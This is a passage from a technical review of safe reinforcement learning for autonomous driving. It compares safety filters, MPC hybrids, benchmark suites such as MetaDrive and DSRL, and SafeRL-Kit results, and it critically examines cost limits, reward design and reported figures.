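Shi and colleagues trained the policy with DDPG in the traffic simulator SUMO. They compared it with a PPO-based controller whose reward included a collision penalty, and with the Gipps model, which always drives at the highest safe speed. The table gives crash rates on a closed loop and on a copy of a motorway interchange near Toronto.

| Test | SECRM-2D | PPO with penalty | Gipps |
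|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, normal traffic | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Loop, heavy traffic | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Loop, emergency braking | 0% | 21% | 0% |
| Interchange, densest overtaking test | 0% | 23% | 14% |
| Interchange, emergency braking | 0% | 24% | 12% |

The car still drove fast under the constraint, averaging 32.5 m/s in normal traffic on the loop, compared with 28.8 m/s for PPO. But it missed its route in 15 per cent of the densest overtaking tests and failed to join the motorway in time in 13 per cent of merging tests.

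Shi and colleagues say the system avoids crashes if it has accurate estimates of the other drivers' reaction times and braking. A simulator can supply these, but a real car can't measure how quickly the driver behind will react. The emergency braking on the interchange was also mild, at 3 m/s².

The Gipps model's crashes are puzzling because it uses the same speed limit and similar rules for optional lane changes. SUMO's own rules governed its compulsory lane changes. This could explain crashes while overtaking, but it can't easily explain the 12 per cent crash rate in the emergency test, where there was no room to change lanes. The merging comparison is also unreliable, because the other controllers' results are almost identical to those from the densest overtaking test.

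### Combining reinforcement learning with model predictive control

Like a predictive safety filter, model predictive control (MPC) replans at every step, but it chooses the actions itself instead of correcting a policy's. To run fast enough, many planners replace the nonlinear constraints with linear approximations around a reference trajectory, usually the previous plan. They then find only solutions close to that plan, so if the car was planning to follow a lorry, they may never find a way to overtake it.

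In *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, first presented at a conference in 2023, Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2025) use a learned policy to supply the reference trajectory. They simulate the policy over the planning period and linearize around the result. The planner doesn't have to follow this trajectory, but having it as a reference lets the planner find a different kind of plan. The policy is trained using PPO with a multiplier for each state and a hand-designed measure of danger.

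The tests covered 1,000 episodes on a simulated three-lane motorway, with vehicles about 25 metres apart in light traffic and 15 metres apart in dense traffic. The table shows how many episodes ended in a collision or with the car off the road.

| Method | Light traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|
| MPC alone | 62.5% | 78.8% |
| Learned policy alone | 30.8% | 54.0% |
| Combination | 21.5% | 35.3% |

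The combination is clearly better than either part, but it still fails in more than a third of episodes in dense traffic. A vehicle model alone evidently doesn't ensure safety. The planner can relax its collision constraints for a penalty so that it always finds a plan, and the plan doesn't have to end in a control-invariant set. The other vehicles never changed lanes, so real traffic would be harder.

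### A learned filter that engineers can verify

Yin and colleagues keep the quadratic program of a predictive safety filter but learn its constraints instead of deriving them from a model. The program is

minimise ½yᵀPy + qᵀy subject to Hy + Wx + b ≥ 0

where x is the state and y the planned sequence of actions. P and q are known because they only express closeness to the proposed action. PPO learns H, W and b from a reward that penalises violations and unnecessary corrections. During training, the solver runs about ten iterations, written out as network layers as in USL.

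This structure lets engineers check the finished filter mathematically. They search for a state inside the safe set and a proposed action for which the filtered action would lead out of the set. Replacing the quadratic program with its KKT conditions turns this search from two nested optimisation problems into one. That problem is still hard to solve exactly, but a simplified version gives a bound on the worst case. If the bound rules out a violation, it certifies that the system never leaves the set.

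The certificate requires a linear model of the system, so only the training is model-free. It also assumes that the solver runs until it converges, rather than stopping after ten iterations. The search covers only states in which the learned program has a solution, so engineers must check separately that a solution exists in every safe state.

Yin and colleagues report no computed certificate for the filters they tested. Their evidence comes from experiments on a cart with a pole, a set of water tanks and a simple moving mass. When they added strong disturbances to the controller's commands in the pole-balancing task, the unfiltered system broke its limits on 85 per cent of steps, an ordinary learned network on 9.6 per cent and their filter on none. Their filter also used about 1/36 as much computation per step as the model-based filter, which failed in this test because its solver found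 no permitted action.

That failure is weak evidence against model-based filters in general. The same failure occurred with the moving mass, for which the linear model is exact. In that case, a correct filter that starts in a state with a valid plan can't run out of plans, so either the tested filter's terminal set was faulty or some tests began outside the region the filter covers.

### Learning the backup manoeuvre

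*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) addresses two common objections to guaranteed safety, that safe sets are too small and take too long to compute. Its method, PS2-RL, builds on backup control barrier functions and learns the backup policy, because the size of the safe set depends on how good that policy is.

An engineer first proves by hand that a simple controller can keep the vehicle inside a small base set, for example near the middle of its lane at a steady speed. Reinforcement learning then trains a backup policy to reach this set. The return is βᴺ, with β below 1, if the vehicle arrives after N steps, and 0 if it leaves the safe region first, so the policy learns to arrive quickly. The policy network doesn't have to be verified, because the filter simulates it from the current state and uses it only if the simulated vehicle reaches the base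 set. A poor backup policy therefore makes the car more cautious but not less safe.

In the next phase, the task policy learns with the filter attached, and the gradient passes through the projection. When Yun and colleagues added the filter only after training, a simulated drone stayed just as safe but followed its path 41 to 45 per cent less accurately.

They also tested a simple vehicle that had to stay within 1.8 metres of the lane centre while following a winding path that swung out to 2.5 metres from it. Each method ran for 10,000 episodes.

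| Method | Safe episodes | Typical sideways error |
|---|---|---|
| SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | 30.0% | 0.52 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 0.68 m |
| Barrier function without a backup | 100% | 1.75 m |
| PS2-RL with a hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m |
| PS2-RL with a learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m |

Replacing the hand-designed backup with the learned one nearly halved the error. In a separate test with a longer backup manoeuvre, the learned safe set covered 98 per cent of the largest possible safe set on the slice of states compared. Much of the caution in such filters evidently comes from poor backups rather than from the guarantee itself. Model predictive shielding also has a theoretical safety guarantee, yet 2.2 per cent of its episodes were unsafe, which shows how much safety depends on the details of the implementation.

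PS2-RL needs no grid, and the time it takes to simulate the backup grows with roughly the cube of the number of state variables. For a drone with ten state variables, PS2-RL took 0.62 milliseconds per decision. Constraining the drone by two walls as well as a height limit raised the number of inequalities from 110 to 312 but increased the time per decision by only 32 per cent.

The guarantee requires a known, deterministic model, and Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics, camera-based limits and real hardware to later work. None of their tests included other vehicles. Ten variables fully describe the state of one drone, but the state of a car in traffic also includes the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, whose next actions are unknown.

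A better backup can't remove the caution this uncertainty causes. Suppose the car is about to merge at 25 m/s in front of a driver who is doing 30 m/s, needs one second to react and brakes as hard as the car does. By the safe-gap formula, that driver must be at least 49 metres behind. The car can shorten this distance to 32 metres by speeding up to 30 m/s before merging, or it can assume that the driver reacts faster, which makes the merge unsafe if the driver is looking at a phone.

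## Choosing a benchmark suite

Many of the methods described so far have been tested only on pole balancing, drones and small robots, and those results are weak evidence about driving in traffic. Researchers usually run such tests on a benchmark suite, a shared collection of simulated tasks that return a reward and a cost at every step. MetaDrive's safe-driving environment is the best place to start for a driving project because it has roads and traffic and runs on an ordinary computer. The other suites are useful for narrower purposes, such as finding errors in new code, comparing a learned policy with a controller based on a vehicle model, or learning from recorded trips.

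### General suites

OpenAI's Safety Gym set the pattern for most later suites. A simulated robot must reach goals, press buttons or push a box, and it incurs a cost when it enters a hazard zone or hits an obstacle. The "car" is a small wheeled robot on an open floor, with no lanes or traffic. OpenAI released the suite with implementations of CPO and the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO. Safety Gym is a poor choice for new projects because it depends on mujoco-py, a Python interface to the MuJoCo physics engine. Updates and support for mujoco-py stopped after 2021, according to *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2023).

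Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, works with MuJoCo directly and installs with one command. It adds a racing car, an ant-like robot and new tasks, such as running as fast as possible under a speed limit. It also supports camera input with or without depth. Its companion library, SafePO, contains 16 algorithms. *SB-TRPO* (2025) credits Ji and colleagues with maintaining and extending the suite.

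Bullet-Safety-Gym is a variant of Safety Gym that uses a different physics engine, PyBullet. The agent is a ball, car, drone or ant that runs forward or circles, and it incurs a cost for leaving a safe region or going too fast. According to *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bullet-Safety-Gym has shorter episodes than Safety-Gymnasium, which makes it convenient for a first check of new code.

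Safe-control-gym (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) is worth considering for teams that want to compare a learned policy with a barrier function or model predictive control. Its simulator gives controllers access to the equations of motion and the constraints. It can also test every method under the same disturbances to the commands, sensor readings or mass. It simulates a cart with a pole and a quadrotor, but not a car.

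GUARD is easy to customise, includes its own implementations of the algorithms, and has good coverage of state-wise methods like those of Zhao and colleagues. Its tasks are mostly robot locomotion, and *GUARD* lists off-policy methods as future work. The lack of off-policy methods is a drawback for driving projects, which usually have few environment steps for training.

The newest suite is CRAX, by Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026). It runs simulation and training on a graphics processor, which makes training up to 200 times faster than on comparable suites. It has eight robot tasks, each at three difficulty levels, and seven safe learning algorithms, none of which was best on every task.

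A benchmark's speed matters because a fair comparison needs repeated runs. Tomilin and colleagues found that confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five runs and only slowly after that. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) used ten runs per method on robot tasks but only one on SMARTS, a driving simulator, because training there took so long. With only one run each, one method can outperform another because of a lucky start rather than a better algorithm.

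### Algorithm libraries

SafePO keeps each algorithm in a single file, so a developer can read or change one without tracing it through a large code base. However, the 2022 survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* describes an early version as a collection of on-policy methods.

*OmniSafe* (2023) presents a modular, extensively documented library that works with popular environments and can distribute training over several processes. It covers on-policy, off-policy and offline methods, so it suits a team that wants to try several kinds of algorithm on its own simulator. SafeRL-Kit is smaller, but Zhang and colleagues built it for driving.

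### Driving environments and recorded data

MetaDrive builds maps by joining road blocks such as straights, curves, ramps, roundabouts and intersections. Its safe-driving environment adds cones, crash barriers and broken-down vehicles. MetaDrive doesn't include a library of safe learning algorithms, but it works with common training software, including RLlib and Stable-Baselines3. Li and colleagues report speeds of up to 300 frames per second on a standard PC. At that speed, if each step is one frame, a million steps take just under an hour, not counting the time to update the networks.

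*Learn-to-Race* (2021) introduced a simulator for a single racing car. The car receives photorealistic camera images, and the danger is leaving the track at high speed. *Learn-to-Race Challenge 2022* (2022) describes a competition in which teams could train on one track but had only limited access to the test track, where they needed the fastest time without safety violations. One team reports in *Learn 2 Rage* (2024) that its direct reinforcement learning approach did much worse than its other solution. The environment is a good test of vehicle control near the physical limits but has no ordinary traffic.

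Wang, Krasowski and Althoff built CommonRoad-RL for planning a car's motion through a collection of road scenarios, many of them from recorded traffic. Its strength is that researchers can change the reward, the observations, the action space or the vehicle model and compare the results. Its main weakness is its age, as CommonRoad's documentation still specifies Python 3.7, which stopped receiving security updates in 2023.

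DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning) supplies recordings for offline learning on 38 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive. The nine MetaDrive tasks combine three levels of road difficulty with three traffic densities (*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, 2026).

| Suite | Tasks | Observations and actions | Cost | Does an unsafe step end the episode? | Algorithms supplied | Age and upkeep |
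|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | Reach goals, press buttons, push boxes | Lidar-like vector; motor commands | Hazards, obstacles | No | CPO, PPO- and TRPO-Lagrangian | 2019; outdated |
| Safety-Gymnasium | Same, plus circling and speed limits | Vector or camera; motor commands | Hazards, obstacles, speeding | No | 16 in SafePO | 2023; successor to Safety Gym |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | Run or circle | Vector; motor commands | Leaving the safe region, speeding | No | A few baselines | 2022; still used through DSRL |
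| safe-control-gym | Balance a pole, fly a quadrotor | Physical state; force or thrust | Breaking a set limit | Adjustable | Control and learning methods | 2021 |
| GUARD | Mostly robot locomotion | Vector; motor commands | Hazards | No | On-policy methods | 2023 |
| CRAX | Robot navigation and movement | Vector or camera; motor commands | Hazards, speed, height, contact | No | 7 safe methods | 2026 |
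| MetaDrive (safe driving) | Reach a destination in traffic | Vector or camera; steering and throttle | Collisions, leaving the road | Only leaving the road | None of its own | 2021; documentation shows version 0.4.3 |
| Learn-to-Race | Race around a track | Camera and vehicle data; steering and acceleration | Leaving the track | Yes | Reference examples | 2021; challenge in 2022 |
| CommonRoad-RL | Plan motion in road scenarios | Adjustable | Penalties in the reward | Yes, adjustable | Through Stable Baselines | Release 2023.1 |
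| DSRL | 38 offline tasks | As in the original suites | As in the original suites, plus speeding in MetaDrive | No for most costs | Offline baselines | 2023; still used in 2026 |

A developer should install a suite and run one of its examples before committing to it. An old suite may still be fine for reproducing a published result, but every new feature will have to work with its old software.

### One MetaDrive episode

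At MetaDrive's default traffic density of 0.1, a map has about eight vehicles on average besides the agent's car, and they stand still until the agent's car comes near. Raising the density to 0.5 increases the average to about 43.

The car chooses an action every 0.1 seconds. Its lidar gives distances as fractions of its 50-metre range, so a reading of 0.4 means the cone is 20 metres away.

At a steady 54 km/h, the car covers 1.5 metres per step and earns about 1.57 points, nearly all of it for progress.

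The car then clips the cone and stays in contact with it for two steps. Under the reward function in MetaDrive's *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, a collision replaces the step's whole reward with −5. The simulator also returns a cost of 1 for each of the two steps. The trip continues, and the car receives +10 on the last step for arriving.

If the trip takes 200 steps, the total reward is 309 and the total cost is 2. Without the collision, the reward would have been 322. The trip counts as a success either way because the success rate measures only whether the car arrived.

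Leaving the road has the same reward and cost as one step of contact, but it ends the trip. The total cost can therefore be higher for a minor accident than for a serious one. A car that touches a parked van for three seconds incurs a cost of 30, while one that leaves the road at full speed incurs 1. A policy that drove off the road on every trip, without hitting anything first, would meet a limit of 1 per trip. Li and colleagues set this limit, and none of their three constrained methods met it in testing.

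MetaDrive's documentation could also mislead developers in two places. The settings include a cost of 1 for hitting a pedestrian, but the printed cost function never uses it. This matters only if a developer adds pedestrians, because the generated scenes have none. In MetaDrive's *Environments*, an example sets the cost of hitting a cone to −5, so a constrained algorithm would learn that hitting cones reduces its total cost. A developer should drive into an object on purpose and check the sign and size of the cost before training.

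### How a cost budget changes the verdict

Papers set different limits for what counts as safe, so "safe" in a results table means little unless the limit is also given. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its cost stays below 25 per episode. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* allows 5 unsafe steps in 1,000 on its speed-limit tasks. *SB-TRPO* sets the limit to 0.

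DSRL shows how much the cost limit can matter for driving. Its standard test, as described in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), uses limits of 10, 20 and 40 for the MetaDrive tasks. The test divides a policy's cost by the limit, averages the results, and counts the policy as safe if the average is below 1.

The same policy, with 9 unsafe steps per trip, would be safe under all three DSRL limits, but it would have nine times as many unsafe steps as Li and colleagues allow and would fail under a limit of 0.

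Averaging over the limits makes the test even more lenient. A policy whose cost is always 15 gets 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, which average 0.875, so it counts as safe despite exceeding the strictest limit by 50%. Any constant cost up to 17 would pass.

A budget above zero is useful for testing whether an algorithm can meet a chosen limit without becoming much more cautious than necessary. Someone judging a driving policy, however, should ask for both the completion rate and the share of trips with at least one unsafe step.

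Benchmarks can also differ in their unit of cost. In the SMARTS task, colliding, leaving the road and driving into oncoming traffic each incur a cost of 10. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the cost in DSRL's MetaDrive tasks as covering collisions, leaving the road and speeding. Some later papers, including *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), omit speeding from their descriptions. A total of 10 can therefore mean one crash, ten steps of contact or one second of speeding. Recording each type of violation separately removes the ambiguity.

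### A collision penalty left in the reward

MetaDrive's collision penalty of −5 can also distort a comparison between algorithms. The documentation lists this penalty for the ordinary environment and describes the safe-driving environment's reward as similar, so a researcher should assume the penalty applies there too unless a test shows otherwise.

Suppose an action is certain to cause one step of contact and has no later effect. At 54 km/h, the car gets a reward of −5 instead of 1.57, a loss of 6.57. EPO, with its usual settings of κ = 5 and δ = 0.1, adds a penalty of 5 × (1 − 0.1) = 4.5, so more than half of the deterrent comes from the reward.

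Because this reward penalizes collisions, an "unconstrained" algorithm trained on it is an ordinary penalty method with a fixed weight. Comparing it with EPO shows what the constraint adds to that penalty, which may be much less than the constraint would achieve alone.

Setting the penalty to 0 doesn't fully separate reward from cost. The code replaces the step's reward with the penalty instead of subtracting it, so the car would still earn nothing while in contact. Complete separation requires a new reward function, which MetaDrive allows developers to write. Keeping the penalty may be sensible for a product, but a test of a constrained method should leave it out or report results with and without it.

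The size of such penalties also varies between simulators. By default, the PufferDrive simulator from Emerge Lab gives +1 for reaching the goal, −0.5 for a collision and −0.2 for leaving the road. A car that collides for one step on the way to its goal still earns 0.5, more than it would by staying still, so a high PufferDrive score doesn't rule out frequent collisions.

Even within one simulator, scores are comparable only if the settings match. Zhang and colleagues doubled MetaDrive's original traffic density to make their task harder, so their cost rates can't be compared directly with the results of Li and colleagues. Software updates can also change results. Li and colleagues note that their figures for traffic with several learning cars differ from those in an earlier paper because MetaDrive had changed. A report should include the simulator version and the complete settings.

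### Vector or camera input

A vector of lidar distances and speeds is a better input for comparing safety methods than forward-facing camera images or a top-down map. Li and colleagues found that policies learned faster from the vector than from either alternative. Tomilin and colleagues conclude that learning safe policies from images remains largely unsolved, even in simple robot tasks with 64 × 64 pixel images.

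With camera input, a collision may happen because the policy didn't recognise the obstacle or because the safety method failed to avoid it. Using a vector observation instead of images removes most of the recognition failures. If the real car will depend on cameras, the team should test the chosen method again with images, preferably in a simulator such as CARLA, which has more realistic graphics than MetaDrive.

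### Generated or recorded traffic

Generated traffic is easier to learn from because it offers unlimited new roads and the other vehicles react to the car being trained. A developer can also make a particular hazard more common. For example, raising MetaDrive's obstacle setting from 0.1 to 1 on a map of five curves increased the number of obstacles from 12 to 27. But the generated scenes contain no pedestrians or cyclists, and the other drivers follow simple rules.

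MetaDrive can load recorded traffic, with real road layouts and manoeuvres, from datasets such as Waymo's and nuScenes. But recorded vehicles normally repeat their original movements whatever the learning car does. If the learning car brakes where the original driver didn't, the vehicle behind runs into it. The cost function counts this as a collision, so the policy may learn that braking is dangerous. MetaDrive has a setting that makes recorded vehicles react, and developers should switch it on for training, although the reactions are only as realistic as the rules that control them.

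### Online or offline learning

Online learning is the obvious choice if there is a simulator where crashes are harmless. Offline learning suits a team that has driving logs but can't let an untrained policy drive. With DSRL, such a team can compare algorithms before using its own logs.

For the MetaDrive task with medium roads and medium traffic, DSRL contains 1,000 trips of up to 1,000 steps. Each observation has 261 numbers and each action has two. The total cost of a trip goes up to 50. The researchers varied the aggressiveness of a rule-based driver, so the recordings include both reckless and careful trips. Logs from a company's professional drivers will contain far fewer dangerous actions for a safety critic to learn from, so an algorithm that does well on DSRL may do worse on those logs.

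The recordings can also make reckless driving look safe. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns that some trajectories combine high reward with low cost only because of a lucky starting position. For example, a fast car may happen to meet no obstacles. An algorithm that imitates the best-scoring trajectories would copy the speed even when there are obstacles in the way.

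## How the algorithms compare in one pipeline

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the papers use different simulators, cost limits, networks and amounts of training. Zhang and colleagues built SafeRL-Kit to remove most of these differences. On its driving task, Feasible Actor-Critic (FAC), which learns a penalty weight for each state, had the lowest test cost rate, and the unrolling safety layer (USL) came second. Five runs per algorithm are too few to tell which of the two is better, and both took many more unsafe steps than their safety limit permits.

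### The shared design

Every algorithm in SafeRL-Kit builds on the same TD3 code. By default, each network has two hidden layers of 256 units. The policy and critics use a learning rate of 0.0003, batches of 256 recorded steps, and a discount factor of 0.99 for both reward and cost. All the tasks use a binary cost. Because the algorithms share this code and these settings, a difference in score is more likely to come from the safety method than from other factors, such as a larger critic. The methods still differ in size, since Recovery RL trains a second policy and FAC trains a multiplier network.

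The June 2022 paper covers two tasks, MetaDrive and a simple speed-limit task for a small race car. The December 2022 paper covers six.

| Task | Source of reward | Source of cost | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeedLimit | Four-legged robot runs forward | Going too fast or leaving the track | 500,000 |
| Stabilization | Cart keeps a pole upright | Pole leans too far or swings too fast | 100,000 |
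| PathTracking | Drone follows a circle | Leaving a permitted rectangle | 500,000 |
| SafetyGym | Point robot reaches a goal | Entering any of eight hazard zones | 500,000 |
| PandaPush | Robot arm pushes a cube to a target | Cube hits an obstacle | 100,000 |
| SafeDriving | Car follows its route in MetaDrive | Collision or leaving the road | 1,000,000 |

Zhang and colleagues trained each algorithm five times per task, with different random seeds, and report three measures. The return is the total reward in a test episode. The test cost rate is the fraction of steps in a test episode that are unsafe, and the training cost rate is the same fraction over all of training.

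Training and test cost rates can differ greatly. On Stabilization, Recovery RL ended with a test cost rate of 0.10 per cent, but its training cost rate was 16.63 per cent, not far below plain TD3's 20.01 per cent.

### Results on the driving task

The table combines the driving results of both papers, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. The June paper gives unsafe steps per trip, and the December paper gives cost rates. Exact Penalty Optimization (EPO) is the trained penalty without the correction that USL adds.

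| Algorithm | Completed trips, June (%) | Unsafe steps per trip, June | Completed trips, December (%) | Test cost rate, December (%) | Training cost rate, December (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAC | 68 ± 4 | 3.29 ± 0.50 | 69 ± 4 | 0.66 ± 0.10 | 1.30 ± 0.13 |
| EPO | 73 ± 5 | 4.29 ± 0.71 | – | – | – |
| USL | – | – | 73 ± 4 | 0.85 ± 0.14 | 1.30 ± 0.17 |
| Lagrangian | 74 ± 5 | 9.23 ± 4.88 | 74 ± 5 | 1.85 ± 0.98 | 2.33 ± 0.44 |
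| Safety Layer | 73 ± 5 | 12.91 ± 1.10 | 73 ± 5 | 2.59 ± 0.22 | 3.96 ± 0.68 |
| Recovery RL | 78 ± 6 | 14.18 ± 1.92 | 78 ± 6 | 2.83 ± 0.38 | 5.42 ± 0.25 |
| TD3 | – | – | 80 ± 6 | 3.81 ± 0.51 | 6.22 ± 0.82 |

(The December paper labels the completion figures "return". They are almost certainly success rates, because they match the June success rates and an ordinary MetaDrive trip earns hundreds of points.)

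TD3 serves as the unconstrained reference, but its reward already includes MetaDrive's collision penalty. Zhang and colleagues kept the penalty because the task would otherwise be too hard to learn. TD3's rate of 3.81 per cent is therefore what an ordinary fixed penalty achieves, and FAC's rate is 83 per cent lower.

The safer algorithms mostly completed fewer trips. FAC had the lowest cost and the fewest completed trips, and TD3 had the highest cost and the most. Some of the difference may come from the algorithms ending up at different points on the same trade-off. For example, USL with a heavier penalty might match FAC on both measures. Safety Layer is the clearest exception, because it completed as many trips as USL but had three times the cost rate.

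The confidence intervals leave the order of some algorithms uncertain. The intervals in the June paper are labelled "normal", which usually means 1.96 standard errors on each side. With only five runs, the t-distribution is more appropriate and makes the intervals about 40 per cent wider. The interval for the Lagrangian method's test cost rate then runs from about 0.5 to 3.2 per cent, which includes the averages of all the other safe algorithms. The gap between FAC and USL could also be due to chance. The data do show that FAC and USL are safer than Safety Layer, Recovery RL and TD3.

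FAC and the Lagrangian method take 0.5 milliseconds per action, the same as TD3, while Recovery RL takes 0.6.

### Results on the other five tasks

Each cell gives the average return followed by the test cost rate.

| Algorithm | SpeedLimit | Stabilization | PathTracking | SafetyGym | PandaPush |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USL | 966; 0.63% | 228; 0.00% | 242; 0.17% | 6.36; 1.49% | 0.96; 0.17% |
| FAC | 979; 1.07% | 214; 0.02% | 218; 6.33% | 9.66; 1.84% | 0.92; 3.48% |
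| Lagrangian | 897; 27.17% | 232; 0.03% | 241; 5.77% | 12.28; 2.47% | 0.77; 6.28% |
| Safety Layer | 936; 12.73% | 223; 6.98% | 206; 18.79% | 13.64; 5.17% | 0.55; 6.28% |
| Recovery RL | 966; 15.10% | 204; 0.10% | 229; 6.22% | 12.24; 4.06% | 0.89; 0.66% |
| TD3 | 1,382; 95.34% | 238; 12.89% | 249; 48.40% | 13.65; 5.41% | 0.16; 12.56% |

USL has the lowest test and training cost rates on all five tasks. Its training cost rate ranges from 0.63 per cent on SpeedLimit to 5.36 per cent on PathTracking. Its most convincing result is on PathTracking, where it kept 97 per cent of TD3's return while every other safe method had a cost rate above 5 per cent.

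On SafetyGym, USL had a cost rate of 1.49 per cent but earned less than half of TD3's return. The Lagrangian method kept 90 per cent of TD3's return with a cost rate of 2.47 per cent. Zhang and colleagues say that USL achieves higher or competitive returns with almost no cost across the tasks, but on SafetyGym it does neither.

The returns listed for PandaPush are presumably success rates too. They are positive, but the task gives a reward of −1 until the arm finishes and 0 afterwards, so a true return can't be. Safety Layer and the Lagrangian method have identical cost rates on this task, 6.28 ± 4.44 per cent, so one of them may be a copying error. TD3 was meant to show the highest achievable reward, but here it did worse than every safe method, perhaps because the obstacle lies on the direct route to the target and a policy that ignores it gets the cube stuck.

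### Testing the authors' explanations

Zhang and colleagues say that Safety Layer and Recovery RL are comparatively ineffective, while the Lagrangian method and FAC have significantly lower costs. This fairly summarizes the driving results, apart from the uncertainty about the Lagrangian method, but it doesn't hold on every task. On SpeedLimit, the Lagrangian method had the highest test cost rate of the five safe algorithms, and on PandaPush, Recovery RL was second only to USL.

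They attribute Safety Layer's weakness to its linear model of cost and its one-step view. Both explanations are plausible for a fast car, but neither paper tests them separately, for example by giving the layer a nonlinear model. The results also fit another explanation, that a linear model learns little from a cost that is almost always 0. If so, the layer should help most where unsafe steps are common:

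| Task | TD3's test cost rate | Reduction with Safety Layer | Reduction with USL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeedLimit | 95.34% | 87% | 99% |
| PathTracking | 48.40% | 61% | Over 99% |
| Stabilization | 12.89% | 46% | 100% |
| PandaPush | 12.56% | 50% | 99% |
| SafetyGym | 5.41% | 4% | 72% |
| SafeDriving | 3.81% | 32% | 78% |

Safety Layer's reductions broadly follow this pattern. USL's reductions are also smaller on the two tasks where cost is rarest, so rare costs may make learning harder for every method. But Safety Layer loses much more of its effect on those tasks, as the binary-cost explanation predicts.

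Zhang and colleagues attribute Recovery RL's poor performance to errors in its risk estimate, but neither paper reports measuring these errors. Critic errors alone would not fully explain the result either, because FAC and USL also depend on a safety critic trained on the same kind of data and still do much better on the driving task.

The evidence is stronger that an oscillating multiplier explains the Lagrangian method's results. The tests with different learning rates support this, as does the method's confidence interval on the driving task, which is seven times as wide as USL's. But FAC's interval is narrower than USL's, even though Zhang and colleagues found FAC more sensitive to the learning rate than the Lagrangian method. A multiplier network can evidently give consistent results when its learning rate suits the task.

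They explain USL's success partly by its fixed penalty weight. If that were the main reason, the penalty without correction should generally beat FAC. In the ablation, it had a cost rate of 5.05 per cent on SpeedLimit, compared with 1.07 per cent for FAC. It did much better than FAC on PathTracking, but on the driving task EPO had slightly more unsafe steps per trip than FAC. The fixed weight is simpler to set, but these results don't show that it is generally safer.

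### Matching results for EPO and USL

The driving results of the two papers are closely related. Dividing the June paper's unsafe steps per trip by 500 gives the December paper's test cost rates:

| June algorithm | June cost divided by 500 (%) | December algorithm | December test cost rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAC | 0.66 ± 0.10 | FAC | 0.66 ± 0.10 |
| Lagrangian | 1.85 ± 0.98 | Lagrangian | 1.85 ± 0.98 |
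| Safety Layer | 2.58 ± 0.22 | Safety Layer | 2.59 ± 0.22 |
| Recovery RL | 2.84 ± 0.38 | Recovery RL | 2.83 ± 0.38 |
| EPO | 0.86 ± 0.14 | USL | 0.85 ± 0.14 |

Matching results for FAC, the Lagrangian method, Safety Layer and Recovery RL are unremarkable, because researchers often reuse earlier results for comparison. But EPO and USL are different algorithms, and their averages and intervals also agree to within 0.01 percentage points, for reasons that can't be determined from the published figures.

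EPO has no correction and did as well as USL, so these figures provide no evidence that correcting actions makes the car safer. The correction may still help a car, but the ablation included no driving task.

The divisor also affects how to read the cost rates, because a test cost rate by definition depends on episode length. The June paper sets a maximum of 1,000 steps per trip. If trips lasted 250 steps on average, 4.29 unsafe steps per trip would be a rate of about 1.7 per cent, not 0.86 per cent. The number of unsafe steps per trip is safer to quote because it doesn't depend on trip length.

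Even that number doesn't measure how many trips were unsafe. An average of 4.29 could come from a few steps of contact on nearly every trip, or from about 43 steps on one trip in ten.

### Whether the policies met their limit

A long-run cost rate of p gives an average Q_c of p/(1−γ), so the safety limit of Q_c ≤ 0.1 permits a rate of at most 0.1 per cent. USL's rate of 0.85 per cent gives an average Q_c of about 0.85, and FAC's gives 0.66, both far above the limit.

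The formula assumes an endless drive. On a real trip, Q_c is lower near the end because fewer steps remain in which the car could be unsafe. If unsafe steps are spread evenly, USL's average Q_c is about 0.68 for 500-step trips and 0.49 for 200-step trips, both still above the limit.

An average also doesn't show how many states break the limit. Q_c could be 0.1 in 99 per cent of states and 58 in the rest, and the average would still be 0.68. Q_c is as high as 58 when a car is about to begin a contact lasting more than 80 steps. Some of the states with a high Q_c may have had no safe action available.

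The published results contain only returns and cost rates, so they don't show whether the safety critic missed the danger or the penalty and correction failed to remove it.

USL, FAC, the Lagrangian method and Recovery RL all had test cost rates of 0.1 per cent or less on Stabilization. No algorithm reached that level on the other five tasks, though USL's 0.17 per cent on PathTracking and PandaPush might also be within the limit if the episodes were short.

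The gap also matters for the Lagrangian method, whose multiplier rises while the average predicted cost is above the limit. The method's test cost rate of 1.85 per cent suggests an average Q_c well above 0.1. If its safety critic was roughly accurate, the multiplier was still rising when training stopped, so more training might have reduced the method's cost. USL's penalty weight, by contrast, was fixed from the start.

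### What limits the ranking

The binary cost puts Safety Layer at a disadvantage, so its low rank is weak evidence of how it would perform with lidar distances as safety signals.

Zhang and colleagues also chose the settings for the methods competing with their own. They used mostly the same settings on every task, which is a reasonable test of whether a method works without adjustment. But the Lagrangian method and FAC are sensitive to the multiplier's learning rate, so tuning them separately for each task might improve both. It could also improve USL, whose penalty weight was 5 on every task.

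The cost limit for Safety Layer is also not entirely clear. The June paper lists 0.02 and the December paper lists 0.1, yet the driving results match. Either the change made almost no difference or one of the listed limits wasn't used in these runs.

SpeedLimit is a different task in each paper. In June, a four-wheeled car had to stay below 1.5 m/s. In December, the task used a four-legged robot, with a limit of 1.5 m/s in the main text and 0.15 m/s in the appendix. The change reverses part of the ranking:

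| Algorithm | Car: return | Car: unsafe steps per episode | Four-legged robot: test cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
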